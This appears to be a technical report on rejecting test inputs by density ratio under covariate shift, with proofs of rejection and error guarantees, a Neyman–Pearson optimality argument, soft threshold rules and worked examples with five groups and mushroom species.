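# Rejecting inputs that are much more probable at test time than in training: density-ratio rules under covariate shift

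## Covariate shift, rejection and the density ratio

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input, such as "normal" or "abnormal" to a lung scan, and a learning procedure fits it to labelled examples. Standard theorems guarantee few errors if the inputs that arrive in use come from the same distribution as the training examples, but the two distributions often differ. Density-ratio rejection is one way to limit the resulting errors. The system makes no prediction on any input that is many times more probable in use than in training, and passes it to a person or to a slower and costlier procedure.

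Write P for the distribution of inputs in training and Q for their distribution at test time, meaning the period in which people actually use the classifier. The density ratio of an input x is r(x) = Q(x)/P(x), the number of times more probable x is at test time than in training. It equals 1 where nothing has changed, and it is infinite where Q(x) is positive and P(x) is zero. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, call the places with an infinite ratio "blind spots". (For inputs that vary continuously, P(x) and Q(x) are densities, hence the name. With a countable set of inputs, each x simply has a probability of its own.)

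In statistics, a covariate is an input variable. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, define covariate shift as a setting where the distribution of inputs differs between training and test, while the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use a simpler version in which one fixed function f gives the correct label of every input in both training and test.

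For example, suppose the inputs fall into five groups, and all inputs within a group have the same density ratio.

| Group | P | Q | Ratio r | Error rate within the group | Contribution to error under P | Contribution to error under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.0012 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.18 | 2 | 1% | 0.0009 | 0.0018 |
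| D | 0.01 | 0.12 | 12 | 14% | 0.0014 | 0.0168 |
| E | 0 | 0.10 | infinite | 50% (stipulated) | 0 | 0.0500 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 0.0050 | 0.0707 |

The classifier errs on 0.5% of inputs from P and about 7% of inputs from Q. Groups D and E make up 22% of the test inputs but account for about 94% of the errors on them. The classifier is also weak on group D under P, but D is so rare there that this has little effect on the average error. A validation set of 1,000 inputs from P would contain about ten from D, with one or two errors among them. No validation set from P would contain inputs from group E, so the 50% error rate for that group has to be an assumption.

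### If the correct label changes

The density ratio is useful only if the second half of the definition holds, that is, if the labels do not change. Suppose that the correct label of every input in group B flips at test time. The classifier, which was right on 99.5% of group B, is now wrong on 99.5% of it, and its error under Q rises from 0.0707 to 0.3677. The density ratio of group B is still exactly 1. The flip does not alter any quantity that depends only on the inputs, so no amount of unlabelled test data can reveal it.

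Papers use different names for a change in the label given the input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls it "concept drift", describes it as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, and uses "label shift" for a change in how often each label occurs. Goldwasser and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in f, which they do not address. They argue that a fixed f is reasonable in several applications, though not in all. For example, whether an image is illegal under United States law depends only on its content, so the correct label stays the same until the law changes.

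The assumption places almost no constraint on group E, because there are no training labels there for the test labels to differ from. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats this as a defect of existing definitions of label change, which fail where training and test inputs do not overlap. It proposes a definition that pairs test inputs with training inputs and compares the labels in each pair. For rejection, the choice of definition makes no practical difference, because the training data provide no grounds for a prediction on E.

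### Why a learner that always answers cannot be safe

The guarantees use two notions from learning theory. An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) returns the function in a given class that makes the fewest errors on a given dataset. The VC dimension d of a class is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and a larger d means that the learner needs more examples. For intervals on a line, d is 2, since no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. Kalai and Kanade recall the standard result that if the true f belongs to the class and the n training labels contain no mistakes, then any function in the class that fits all of them, such as the one an ERM returns, has an error rate of about d/n on fresh inputs from P, up to logarithmic factors.

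That result covers only P, and no learner that must always answer can match it for an arbitrary Q. Suppose the class contains two labelling rules that agree on groups A to D and disagree on every input in E. The training data look the same whichever rule is true, so the learner produces the same classifier. On each input in E, that classifier is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Its error rates on E under the two rules therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. More examples from P would not change this. No learner can therefore guarantee an error rate below 50% on E, which is why the table stipulates that figure. If Q consisted of E alone, 50% would be the error rate of the whole system.

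Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the point with lung scans. A classifier trained only on scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19, because none of its examples could show a disease that did not yet exist. They cite radiological work from 2020 that found these abnormalities clearly visible in many scans, so the classifier may miss signs that a radiologist would notice.

A malicious user can do as much harm in a familiar region as in an unfamiliar one. The classifier in the example errs on one input in 500 even in group A, where it is most accurate. Someone who finds one such input can submit it repeatedly. Q then puts all its probability on that input, and the test error is 100%, while the error under P remains half a percent. Goldwasser and colleagues staged this attack on a classifier of handwritten letters. Their concern is spammers who produce endless variants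 of explicit images to get past a content filter. They note that such spammers use conspicuous tricks, such as placing a large coloured rectangle over the picture, so a defence against imperceptible changes does not cover these attacks.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. If a new disease produces many similar scans, each scan may look ordinary by itself, and only the cluster is suspicious. A system that judges inputs one at a time cannot detect the cluster. The density ratio can reveal both the attacker and the cluster because it measures how much more frequent an input is at test time than in training. An input that made up a millionth of P and makes up all of Q has a ratio of a million. Estimating frequency at test time requires a sample of test inputs, which can be unlabelled.

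One option is to assume something about Q. As Kalai and Kanade point out, the usual assumption is an upper bound on the density ratio, which makes rejection unnecessary. Group E violates this assumption outright, and Feng and Tian describe an infinite ratio as "not fixable in general". The other option is to let the system decline to answer.

### Rejection, and how to count errors

A system rejects an input when it gives no prediction on it; other authors write "abstain" or "defer". Such a system consists of a classifier and an accepted set S, the inputs on which it predicts. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons to reject. Ambiguity rejection applies to regions where the model cannot recover the right label, perhaps because the two classes overlap or because the true rule lies outside the model's class of functions.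 Novelty rejection applies to inputs too dissimilar from the training data or, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) puts it, to regions with little or no training data.

A density-ratio rule is closer to novelty rejection, but many novelty detectors use only P and reject whatever was rare in training, whereas the ratio also depends on Q. An input that was rare in training and is equally rare now has a ratio of 1 and is accepted, while the endlessly repeated image from group A is rejected. The rule also works without using the classifier, which makes it what Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated rejector. One can add it to an existing classifier, but it doesn't benefit from information from that classifier about its mistakes.

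Three rates describe how such a system performs. The training rejection rate is the probability that a fresh input from P falls outside S. The test rejection rate is the same probability for an input from Q, and the acceptance rate is one minus the test rejection rate. The test error is the probability that an input from Q is both inside S and misclassified. If the system in the example accepts groups A, B and C and rejects D and E, its training rejection rate is 0.01, its test rejection rate is 0.22, and its test error falls from 0.0707 to 0.0039.

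Goldwasser and colleagues track the training rejection rate because no useful absolute limit on the test rejection rate can hold for every Q. If all test inputs came from group E, for example, it would be correct to reject every one of them. The training rejection rate works as a false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs that the system would turn away, and a good rule can keep it small whatever Q is. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that it may still look like the wrong thing to track, since users experience rejections at test time. PQ learning is their name for the task of keeping the training rejection rate and the test error small together, given labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q.

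The test rejection rate is at most the training rejection rate plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over all inputs where that difference is positive. It runs from 0, when the distributions are equal, to 1, when they have no inputs in common. The bound holds because one can produce a draw from Q by drawing from P and then changing the result with probability equal to the distance. In the example, the distance is 0.09 + 0.11 + 0.10 = 0.30, so the bound is 0.31, while the actual test rejection rate is 0.22. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the bound can be much looser than that.

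The test error defined above divides by all test inputs, but many papers divide by accepted inputs only, so the definitions need checking before results are compared across papers. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) uses the usual terms, "coverage" for the fraction of inputs on which the system predicts and "selective risk" for the error rate among those. *Learn then Test* (2021) likewise defines error conditionally on making a prediction. The two error rates can differ greatly. For example, a system that answered only on group D would have a low test error, 0.0168, but an error rate of 0.14 among accepted inputs.

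In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the version that divides by all inputs "generalized risk". They consider selective risk useful to a patient whose scan the system has accepted, but argue for using generalized risk to judge the whole system over many thresholds, because selective risk leaves out the rejected cases. Goldwasser and colleagues use both measures in the same paper, proving theorems about the test error over all inputs and plotting experimental errors among accepted inputs only.

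### The price of a rejection

A system that rejects everything makes no errors, so low error alone cannot be the goal. The standard remedy, which goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, is to assign a cost to rejection. Highleyman (1962), who credits Chow with the general solution, gives every misrecognition the same cost, every rejection some smaller cost, and correct recognitions no cost. If an error costs 1, the only number left to choose is the rejection cost, c. The expected cost per test input is then the test error plus c times the test rejection rate. With two possible labels, c should be below one half, because a coin flip already achieves an expected cost of one half without rejecting anything.

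When the probability of error on each input is known, the best policy is to reject exactly the inputs whose probability of error exceeds c, because answering has an expected loss equal to that probability and rejecting has a loss of c. With c = 0.1, the system would reject groups D and E in the example, for an expected loss of 0.0039 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.0259, against 0.0707 for always answering. With c = 0.2, it would reject only E. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied the tradeoff between the error and rejection rates under this rule and showed that one can compute the error rate directly from how the rejection rate varies with the threshold.

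But Chow's policy requires the probability of error on each input, which can't be estimated from training data for group E. The classifier may well assign high confidence to those inputs, but the training examples provide no evidence of whether that confidence is justified. The density ratio can be computed from P and Q without any labels from E.

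## The threshold rule when both distributions are known

The simplest density-ratio rule has one adjustable threshold, k. The system accepts x if Q(x) is at most k times P(x), and rejects it otherwise. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this in an appendix as the natural choice for anyone who knew P and Q. They write the condition as Q(x) ≤ P(x)/ε for some small ε, so k is 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the system rejects every input more than ten times as probable at test time as in training. At any threshold, it also rejects every input in a blind spot, because the ratio there is infinite.

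This is a hard rule, meaning it always treats a given input the same way, whereas Kalai and Kanade also let a system reject an input with some probability between 0 and 1. In practice nobody knows P and Q exactly, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that learning the rule from samples is impossible in general. The case where both are known is still useful because the proofs take only a few lines each and show which assumptions matter.

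### The two guarantees

The rejection guarantee is that the training rejection rate is below 1/k, whatever Q is.

1. Every rejected input has Q(x) > kP(x), which is the same as P(x) < Q(x)/k.
2. Adding this up over all rejected inputs gives a training rejection rate below the test rejection rate divided by k.
3. The test rejection rate is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the training rejection rate is therefore below 1/k.

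If the system rejects nothing, its training rejection rate is zero and the guarantee holds. Line 2 is often more informative than the conclusion. For example, if a system with k = 10 rejects 22% of test inputs, line 2 implies that it rejects less than 2.2% of ordinary ones, while the conclusion implies only that it rejects less than 10%. The argument does not use labels, so the rejection guarantee holds even if the correct labels change.

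The rule guarantees that the test error is at most ke, where e is the classifier's error rate on fresh inputs from P before any rejection. This differs from the number of mistakes on the training examples, which is zero for any classifier that fits them all.

1. Every accepted input has Q(x) ≤ kP(x).
2. Add this up over the accepted inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The left side becomes the test error, and the right side becomes k times the probability that an input from P is both accepted and misclassified.
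3. That probability is at most e, because e also counts the mistakes on rejected inputs. The test error is therefore at most ke.

Line 2 does depend on the labels, since it assumes that the classifier also gets an input wrong in training if it gets it wrong at test time. If the labels of group B flip, as in the earlier example, a system with k = 10 still accepts group B and its test error is 0.3009, above the limit of 0.05 that would hold under this assumption.

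The two guarantees also limit what an attacker can do. If a spammer submits only one misclassified image, which has probability one in a million under P, the system rejects every submission. The test error is zero, and the system rejects only one in a million images from ordinary users. A spammer who knows the rule would do better to spread the submissions over all of the classifier's mistakes and keep each ratio at 10 or below. The mistakes have a total probability of e = 0.005 under P, so they can make up at most 5% of the test distribution before the system starts to reject them.

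### The best threshold for the sum

The goal of PQ learning is a small sum of training rejection rate and test error. For the hard rule, the guarantees bound this sum by 1/k + ke. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a classifier with e = ε² and set k = 1/ε. Then the training rejection rate is below ε, the test error is at most ε²/ε = ε, and the sum is at most 2ε.

We can also start from a given e and choose the k that minimizes the bound. Raising k shrinks 1/k and increases ke, but their product is always e. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best choice is k = 1/√e, and the bound is 2√e. Because of the square root, reducing the bound from 0.2 to 0.02 requires a classifier with one hundredth of the error on P.

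For the classifier in the five-group example, e is 0.005, so the best threshold is about 14.1 and the bound is about 0.141. But a threshold of 14.1 accepts group D, whose ratio is 12, and the sum is then 0.0207. With k = 10, the bound is slightly worse, at 0.15, but the sum is better, at 0.0139. The formula k = 1/√e uses only the overall error rate, so it doesn't account for the classifier's weakness on group D.

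With the standard error rate of about d/n for e, the hard rule achieves a sum of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. A better proof could not remove the square root in general, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes of functions no learner can do better than a constant times √(d/n), even if it knows P and Q exactly.

Their construction is easy to follow with small numbers, say d = 2 and n = 100. The inputs are whole numbers, P is uniform over 1 to 800, and Q is uniform over 1 to 40, so every test input has a ratio of 20. The true f labels exactly two numbers positive, both somewhere among the first 40. A hundred training examples will include about five of those 40 numbers, and probably neither of the positive ones. That leaves the learner with about 35 numbers it has never seen and three things it can do with them:

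- reject them all, for a training rejection rate of about 35/800, or 0.044;
- label them all negative, for a test error of 2/40, or 0.05;
- label them all positive, for a test error above 0.8.

Treating some unseen numbers differently from others does not help on average, because nothing distinguishes them. Knowing that the ratio is 20 does not help either, since it is 20 for both the positive and the negative numbers. The construction puts the ratio close to the point where rejecting and guessing have the same expected loss, which is where a threshold rule helps least.

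### The Neyman–Pearson argument

The hard rule is also optimal in a sense that the guarantees do not establish: among all rules that reject no more of P than it does, it rejects the most of Q. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this in their paper's appendix. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023), a dissertation by a coauthor of that paper, restates the result.

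Let R* be the set of inputs that the hard rule rejects, and let R be the set that some other rule rejects. Each input x has the score Q(x) − kP(x).

1. The score is positive for exactly the inputs in R*.
2. R* therefore has the largest total score of any set, because it contains every positive score and no negative one. In symbols, Q(R*) − kP(R*) ≥ Q(R) − kP(R).
3. Rearranging gives Q(R*) − Q(R) ≥ k(P(R*) − P(R)).
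4. If the other rule rejects no more of P, the right side is zero or more, so Q(R*) ≥ Q(R).

With k = 10, the scores of groups A to E are −5.7, −2.7, −0.72, 0.02 and 0.10. Rejecting D and E gives a total of 0.12, and any other selection of groups gives less.

This is an instance of a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. The statistical test here decides between the null hypothesis that x came from P and the alternative that it came from Q. The training rejection rate is the probability of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis, and the test rejection rate is the probability of rightly rejecting it, known as the power of the test. By the lemma, for a given limit on the probability of wrong rejection, the most powerful test compares the density ratio with a threshold.

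The appendix to *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) sets the problem up for randomised tests, which may reject an observation with a probability between 0 and 1. In the five-group example, a hard rule can only have a training rejection rate of 0, 0.01, 0.10, 0.40 or 1, while a randomised test can also achieve the rates in between. Suppose the operator is willing to reject 5% of ordinary inputs. Rejecting all of groups D and E uses 0.01 of that, and the best use of the remaining 0.04 is to reject four ninths of the inputs in group C at random. This raises the test rejection rate from 0.22 to 0.30. Using the 0.04 on group B instead would raise it only to 0.26, because B has a ratio of 1 and C has a ratio of 2.

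### What "optimal" means here

Every test input comes from Q by definition, whereas in an ordinary hypothesis test the source of the observation is in doubt. More power is always welcome in an ordinary test, but here it means rejecting more of Q and so answering fewer of the questions people ask. For a given rejection rate on training inputs, the most powerful rule accepts the fewest test inputs, which is good only if the classifier would have got the rejected inputs wrong.

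Goldwasser and colleagues use the result as an upper limit on test rejections. Any system that rejects no more of P than the hard rule, even one that never computes a ratio, also rejects no more of Q than the hard rule does.

The hard rule looks more economical if one starts from the error guarantee. Suppose a system accepts some input x with a ratio above k. A classifier that errs on x and nowhere else then has a test error of Q(x), which is more than k times its error under P, and the guarantee fails. So any hard rule that offers the error guarantee for every possible classifier has to reject everything with a ratio above k, and this particular one rejects nothing else. (A randomised rule can accept slightly more, by letting some of those inputs through part of the time.)

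But the operator has one particular classifier, and a different test would be better for it. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to different hypotheses, that the classifier is right on x and that it is wrong on x. The optimal score is then the density of x among correctly classified inputs divided by its density among misclassified ones. For any acceptance rate, accepting the inputs with the highest scores gives the lowest error rate among accepted inputs, which is much closer to what an operator wants. Heng and Soh acknowledge that the true score is not available in practice. Some of their approximations compare an input's distance from training examples the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong, and this comparison is hard to trust in a blind spot like group E.

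In the five groups, the two tests reject inputs in the same order because the classifier's error rate rises with the density ratio. Covariate shift does not guarantee this. If groups B and D swapped error rates, the hard rule with k = 10 would still accept B and reject D, and the test error would be 0.0444 instead of 0.0039. The hard rule would still be optimal in the Neyman–Pearson sense, because P and Q would be unchanged.

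### One hundred known mushrooms and one new one

Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which P and Q look very different but the rule rejects little. A classifier judges from a picture whether a mushroom is edible. Its training data cover 100 species in equal proportions, so each has probability 0.01 under P. The test pictures cover ten species in equal proportions, nine from the training data and one new, so each has probability 0.1 under Q.

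The new species contributes 0.1 to the total variation distance and each of the nine known ones contributes 0.09, for a total of 0.91 out of a possible 1. The hard rule with k = 10 accepts the nine known species, whose ratio is exactly 10, and rejects the new one, whose ratio is infinite. The training rejection rate is therefore zero and the test rejection rate is 0.10. The previous section's general bound on the test rejection rate, which is the training rejection rate plus the total variation distance, is 0.91.

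Most of the total variation distance comes from the 91 species that are missing at test time. Their absence makes the other nine more common, but the classifier was trained on many examples of those nine and has no special trouble with them. The distance includes this change in full, although only the new species gives a reason to reject.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a bound that separates the two effects. For any accepted set and any number Λ, the test rejection rate is at most Λ times the training rejection rate, plus the probability under Q of inputs with a ratio above Λ. The first term covers rejected inputs with a ratio of at most Λ, since their total probability under Q is at most Λ times their total probability under P. The second term covers all other rejected inputs. In the mushroom example, Λ = 10 gives 10 × 0 + 0.10 = 0.10, which equals the actual test rejection rate.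 For the five groups with D and E rejected, Λ = 12 gives 12 × 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.22, which is also exact, while the total variation bound gives 0.31.

The mushroom example also shows that the error guarantee cannot be improved in general. Suppose the classifier mislabels every picture of one of the nine species and makes no mistakes on the other known species. Its error under P is then 0.01. The system accepts that species at test time, so the test error is 0.10, ten times the error under P and the maximum the guarantee allows.

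This result is sensitive to k, though. The density ratios of the nine known species exactly equal the threshold, so with k = 9.9 the system would reject all ten species. The rejection guarantee would still hold, because the training rejection rate would be 0.09, below the bound of about 0.101. A bound on the training rejection rate therefore doesn't ensure that the system answers any of the pictures users send it.

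### The rule on the five groups

With k = 10, the system accepts groups A, B and C and rejects D and E, as in the earlier example. The last two columns below show each group's error bound under the guarantee, which is ten times its contribution to the error under P, and the group's actual test error.

| Group | Ratio r | Decision | Training rejections | Test rejections | Error allowed | Actual test error |
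|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | accept | 0 | 0 | 0.0120 | 0.0006 |
| B | 1 | accept | 0 | 0 | 0.0150 | 0.0015 |
| C | 2 | accept | 0 | 0 | 0.0090 | 0.0018 |
| D | 12 | reject | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.0140 | 0 |
| E | infinite | reject | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.0500 | 0.0039 |

The error rate among the accepted inputs is 0.0039/0.78, or 0.5%. The training rejection rate is 0.01, a tenth of the rejection guarantee's limit of 0.1. Nearly half of the test rejections come from group E, which does not occur in training, so rejecting it does not affect ordinary users.

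The error guarantee is much looser. It allows a test error of 0.05, about thirteen times the actual test error and not far below the 0.0707 that the classifier would have with no rejection. This is partly because line 3 of the proof counts the mistakes on group D, although the system never answers there, which accounts for 0.014 of the 0.05. The other reason is that line 2 treats every accepted input as if its ratio were 10. Groups A, B and C have ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2, so the guarantee overstates their contributions to the test error by factors of 20, 10 and 5 respectively.

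Someone who knows P and Q can get tighter bounds without any new theory. Every threshold from 2 up to just below 12 gives the same decisions, so the guarantees for all of these thresholds apply to the same accepted set. With k = 2, the error guarantee bounds the test error by 0.010. With k just below 12, the rejection guarantee bounds the training rejection rate by 1/12, or about 0.083. Both bounds hold at once, even though neither threshold gives both by itself.

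With this P and Q, 0.010 is also the lowest test error that anyone could guarantee from e alone, because the test error would be exactly 2 × 0.005 if all of the classifier's mistakes under P were in group C. The test error could reach 0.05 only under a different Q, one that made all of the classifier's mistakes ten times as probable as in training. The careful spammer would choose this Q, and 0.05 is the right figure for an operator who has fixed k at 10 and does not yet know Q.

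## Choosing the threshold: errors against acceptance rate

Lowering k makes the hard rule reject more inputs, starting with those with the highest density ratios. In the five-group example, a change in k matters only when it crosses one of the ratios, so only a few outcomes are possible.

| Groups rejected | Threshold k | Training rejection rate | Test rejection rate | Test error | Error among accepted inputs |
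|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no finite k | 0 | 0 | 0.0707 | 7.1% |
| E | 12 or more | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0207 | 2.3% |
| D, E | 2 to just below 12 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.0039 | 0.5% |
| C, D, E | 1 to just below 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0021 | 0.35% |
| B, C, D, E | 0.5 to just below 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.0006 | 0.2% |
| all | below 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |

Rejections become less useful further down the table because, in this example, groups with lower density ratios have lower error rates. Rejecting group E prevents one error for every two rejections, compared with one for every seven in group D and one for every hundred in group C. These figures are the error rates within the groups.

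An operator can usually fill in only the table's two rejection rates, which depend only on the inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues note that held-out data are enough to estimate them. The last two columns require correct labels for test inputs, and an operator without those labels has to choose k in some other way. Researchers who have the labels can trace the whole curve. In their experiment on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a distinguisher, a classifier that tells test inputs from training inputs, and tried many thresholds on its score. Some thresholds gave both a low training rejection rate and a low error rate among accepted test letters.

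### Limits and prices

One way to choose the threshold k is to limit the training rejection rate. If the operator is willing to reject at most 5% of ordinary inputs, the hard rule's guarantee that this rate is at most 1/k allows k = 20 before any test inputs have arrived. In the example, this threshold rejects only group E, so the test error is 0.0207 and none of the 5% allowance is used. An operator who can measure the actual training rejection rate would do better to lower k as far as the limit allows. This leads to k = 2, which rejects 1% of ordinary inputs and has a test error of 0.0039.

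The limit may instead apply to the share of test inputs rejected. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this formulation when nobody can quantify precisely how bad a rejection is and the bottleneck is how fast rejected inputs can be processed. If reviewers can take 15% of the test inputs, the system can send them all of group E and five twelfths of group D, for a test error of 0.0137. But this limit gives no protection against a change in Q. If group E grew to 30% of the test inputs, the system would have to answer half of that group without any relevant training data.

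The operator can also choose k by limiting the test error. Under the hard rule, the test error is at most ke, so a limit of 1% with e = 0.005 gives k = 2. A limit of 0.4% gives k = 0.8, which also rejects group B and accepts only 30% of the test inputs. This threshold is far more cautious than the example needs, since rejecting only D and E reduces the test error to 0.39%, but the operator cannot know that from e alone.

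If the operator knew the probability of error on each input, the density ratio would be unnecessary. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best rule is then a threshold on the probability of error, as in Chow's policy, whether the objective sets a penalty per rejection, a limit on the error rate among accepted inputs, or a minimum acceptance rate. For inputs exactly at the threshold, the system may have to accept or reject at random to meet either of the two limits exactly, whereas with a penalty per rejection both choices give the same expected loss.

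The threshold on the probability of error can be higher than the limit on the error rate among accepted inputs. Suppose that limit is 1%. Groups A, B and C together have an error rate of 0.5%, so the system can also accept some inputs from group D. Accepting a quarter of group D brings the error rate among accepted inputs to 0.0081/0.81, or exactly 1%. The threshold is therefore 14%, the error rate of group D.

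The remaining way to set k is to assign a penalty c to each rejection and minimize the expected loss. With c = 0.1, the row of the table that rejects D and E has the lowest expected loss. The penalty can be hard to choose because, as Franc and colleagues point out, errors and rejections may come in different physical units. A hospital, for example, might have to compare a missed tumour with ten minutes of a radiologist's time. Even with an agreed penalty, the operator needs to know the test error to find the best row. When the operator knows c, e and the two distributions, but not where the classifier makes its mistakes, the best rule differs slightly from the hard rule. The rest of this section shows how to choose k in that case.

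### The soft rule and the excess mass

The hard rule treats two inputs very differently if their ratios lie just on either side of k, as in the mushroom example. Kalai and Kanade use a more gradual rule in one of their proofs. This rule, the soft rule with threshold k, rejects x with probability max(1 − k/r(x), 0). It always accepts an input with a ratio of k or less, rejects an input with a ratio of 2k half the time, and always rejects an input in a blind spot.

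Its test rejection rate takes two lines to work out.

1. The probability that a test input is x and that the system rejects it is Q(x) × max(1 − kP(x)/Q(x), 0), which equals max(Q(x) − kP(x), 0).
2. Adding this up over all x gives the test rejection rate, Σ max(Q(x) − kP(x), 0).

Kalai and Kanade write this sum as D_k, the excess mass of the test distribution that k copies of the training distribution do not cover. In the five-group example with k = 2, two copies of P cover all of groups A, B and C, 0.02 of the 0.12 in group D, and none of the 0.10 in group E, so D_2 = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The soft rule rejects five sixths of group D and all of group E, which is also 0.20 of the test distribution.

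The excess mass is the total score of the set that the hard rule rejects, as in the Neyman–Pearson argument, so it equals the hard rule's test rejection rate minus k times its training rejection rate. With k = 2, this is 0.22 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.20. So the soft rule never rejects more of Q than the hard rule with the same threshold, and it can reject much less. For the mushrooms with k = 9.9, the hard rule rejects everything, while the soft rule rejects the new species and 1% of the pictures of each known species, for a test rejection rate of 0.109.

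The soft rule keeps the same error guarantee despite the extra acceptances. Under this rule, the probability of drawing x at test time and accepting it is the smaller of Q(x) and kP(x). This is at most kP(x), so the test error is still at most ke. By the same argument as for the hard rule, no rule that guarantees this bound for every classifier can reject less of Q.

Kalai and Kanade prove the error guarantee differently, by turning accepted test inputs into a sample from P. They keep each accepted input with probability 1/k and replace all the rest with fresh draws from a suitable distribution. With k = 2, the kept inputs have the following probabilities.

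| Group | Accepted part of Q | Kept (half of it) | P | Still to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 |

The kept inputs never exceed P, so fresh draws from groups A and B can fill the gap exactly. The resulting sample has distribution P, and the classifier errs on it at rate e. Each accepted test input had a one-half chance of entering this sample, so on average the accepted inputs contain at most twice as many errors as the sample. The hard rule would also pass this test, but it would leave unused space in group D.

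The soft rule also rejects fewer ordinary inputs. When r(x) is above k, x contributes P(x)(1 − k/r(x)) to the training rejection rate. Since P(x) = Q(x)/r(x), this equals Q(x) times (1/r(x))(1 − k/r(x)), and the factor after Q(x) is largest at r(x) = 2k, where it is 1/(4k). The training rejection rate is therefore at most 1/(4k), a quarter of the hard rule's limit. The threshold k = 1/(2√e) now minimizes the bound on the sum of training rejection rate and test error, which becomes √e instead of 2√e. For the classifier in the example, the bound falls from about 0.141 to about 0.071.

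### Why total variation overstates the problem

With k = 1, the excess mass is the total variation distance, which is 0.30 in the example. It never increases as k rises. D_2 is 0.20, D_10 is 0.12, and D_k is 0.10 for every k from 12 upwards. The remaining 0.10 comes from group E, which has probability zero under P, so raising k cannot reduce it.

Kalai and Kanade give an example in which D_k falls to zero. P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q is uniform on [0, 1/2], so the density ratio is 2 on the lower half and 0 on the upper half. The total variation distance is 1/2, but D_2 is 0 because Q's density never exceeds twice P's.

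The soft rule with k = 1 would reject half of the test inputs here, even though the training data cover all of Q. With k = 2, it would reject nothing, and the test error would be at most 2e. Each rejection adds c to the loss and the test error is at most ke, so the expected loss is at most cD_k + ke. This bound is c/2 + e for k = 1 and 2e for k = 2, so rejecting nothing gives the better guarantee when e < c/2. With c = 0.1 and e = 0.005, the bounds are 0.055 for k = 1 and 0.010 for k = 2.

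Information theorists call D_k the hockey-stick divergence, because the graph of max(t − k, 0) against t is flat up to k and then rises in a straight line. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026), in *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions*, use it to study how much a privacy mechanism reduces the difference between two distributions. They write it as E_γ and reverse the order of the distributions, so Kalai and Kanade's D_k(P‖Q) is their E_k(Q‖P). *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) notes that for γ above 1 the divergence can be zero even if the two distributions differ, as in the example of the two intervals.

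Other common measures of the difference between distributions are also built from hockey-stick divergences. *Hockey stick f-divergences* (Hiai, Mosonyi and Tomamichel, 2026) describes how to write the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) as an integral of them over different thresholds. The integral combines many values of k into one number, but for rejection it is more useful to keep them separate, because each D_k is the test rejection rate of an actual rule.

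### The lowest worst-case cost

Under the soft rule, a threshold of k guarantees a loss of at most cD_k + ke, and the operator can choose the k that minimizes this bound. If c is below 1 and the operator knows P, Q and e but nothing else about the classifier's mistakes, no other rule can guarantee a smaller loss. The derivation below is this report's own.

Let a(x) be the probability that the system rejects x, and let m(x) be the classifier's error rate on x. The expected loss is the sum over x of Q(x) × [c·a(x) + (1 − a(x))·m(x)]. The operator chooses a, and the worst case is the m that maximizes this loss, given that each m(x) lies between 0 and 1 and the sum of P(x)m(x) is e.

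1. For a fixed a, finding the worst m is a linear program, meaning that both the quantity to maximize and the constraints are linear in m. By linear-programming duality, the largest possible test error equals the minimum over k ≥ 0 of ke + Σ max(Q(x)(1 − a(x)) − kP(x), 0).
2. Now fix k and choose a(x) separately for each x. Raising a(x) adds to the rejection cost at the rate cQ(x). It also shrinks the term for x in the sum at the rate Q(x), until that term reaches zero at a(x) = 1 − k/r(x). Since c is below 1, it pays to go exactly that far. If r(x) is k or less, the term is already zero and the best a(x) is 0. This is the soft rule.
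3. With this choice, every term in the sum is zero and the rejections cost cD_k. The lowest worst-case cost is therefore the minimum over k ≥ 0 of cD_k + ke.

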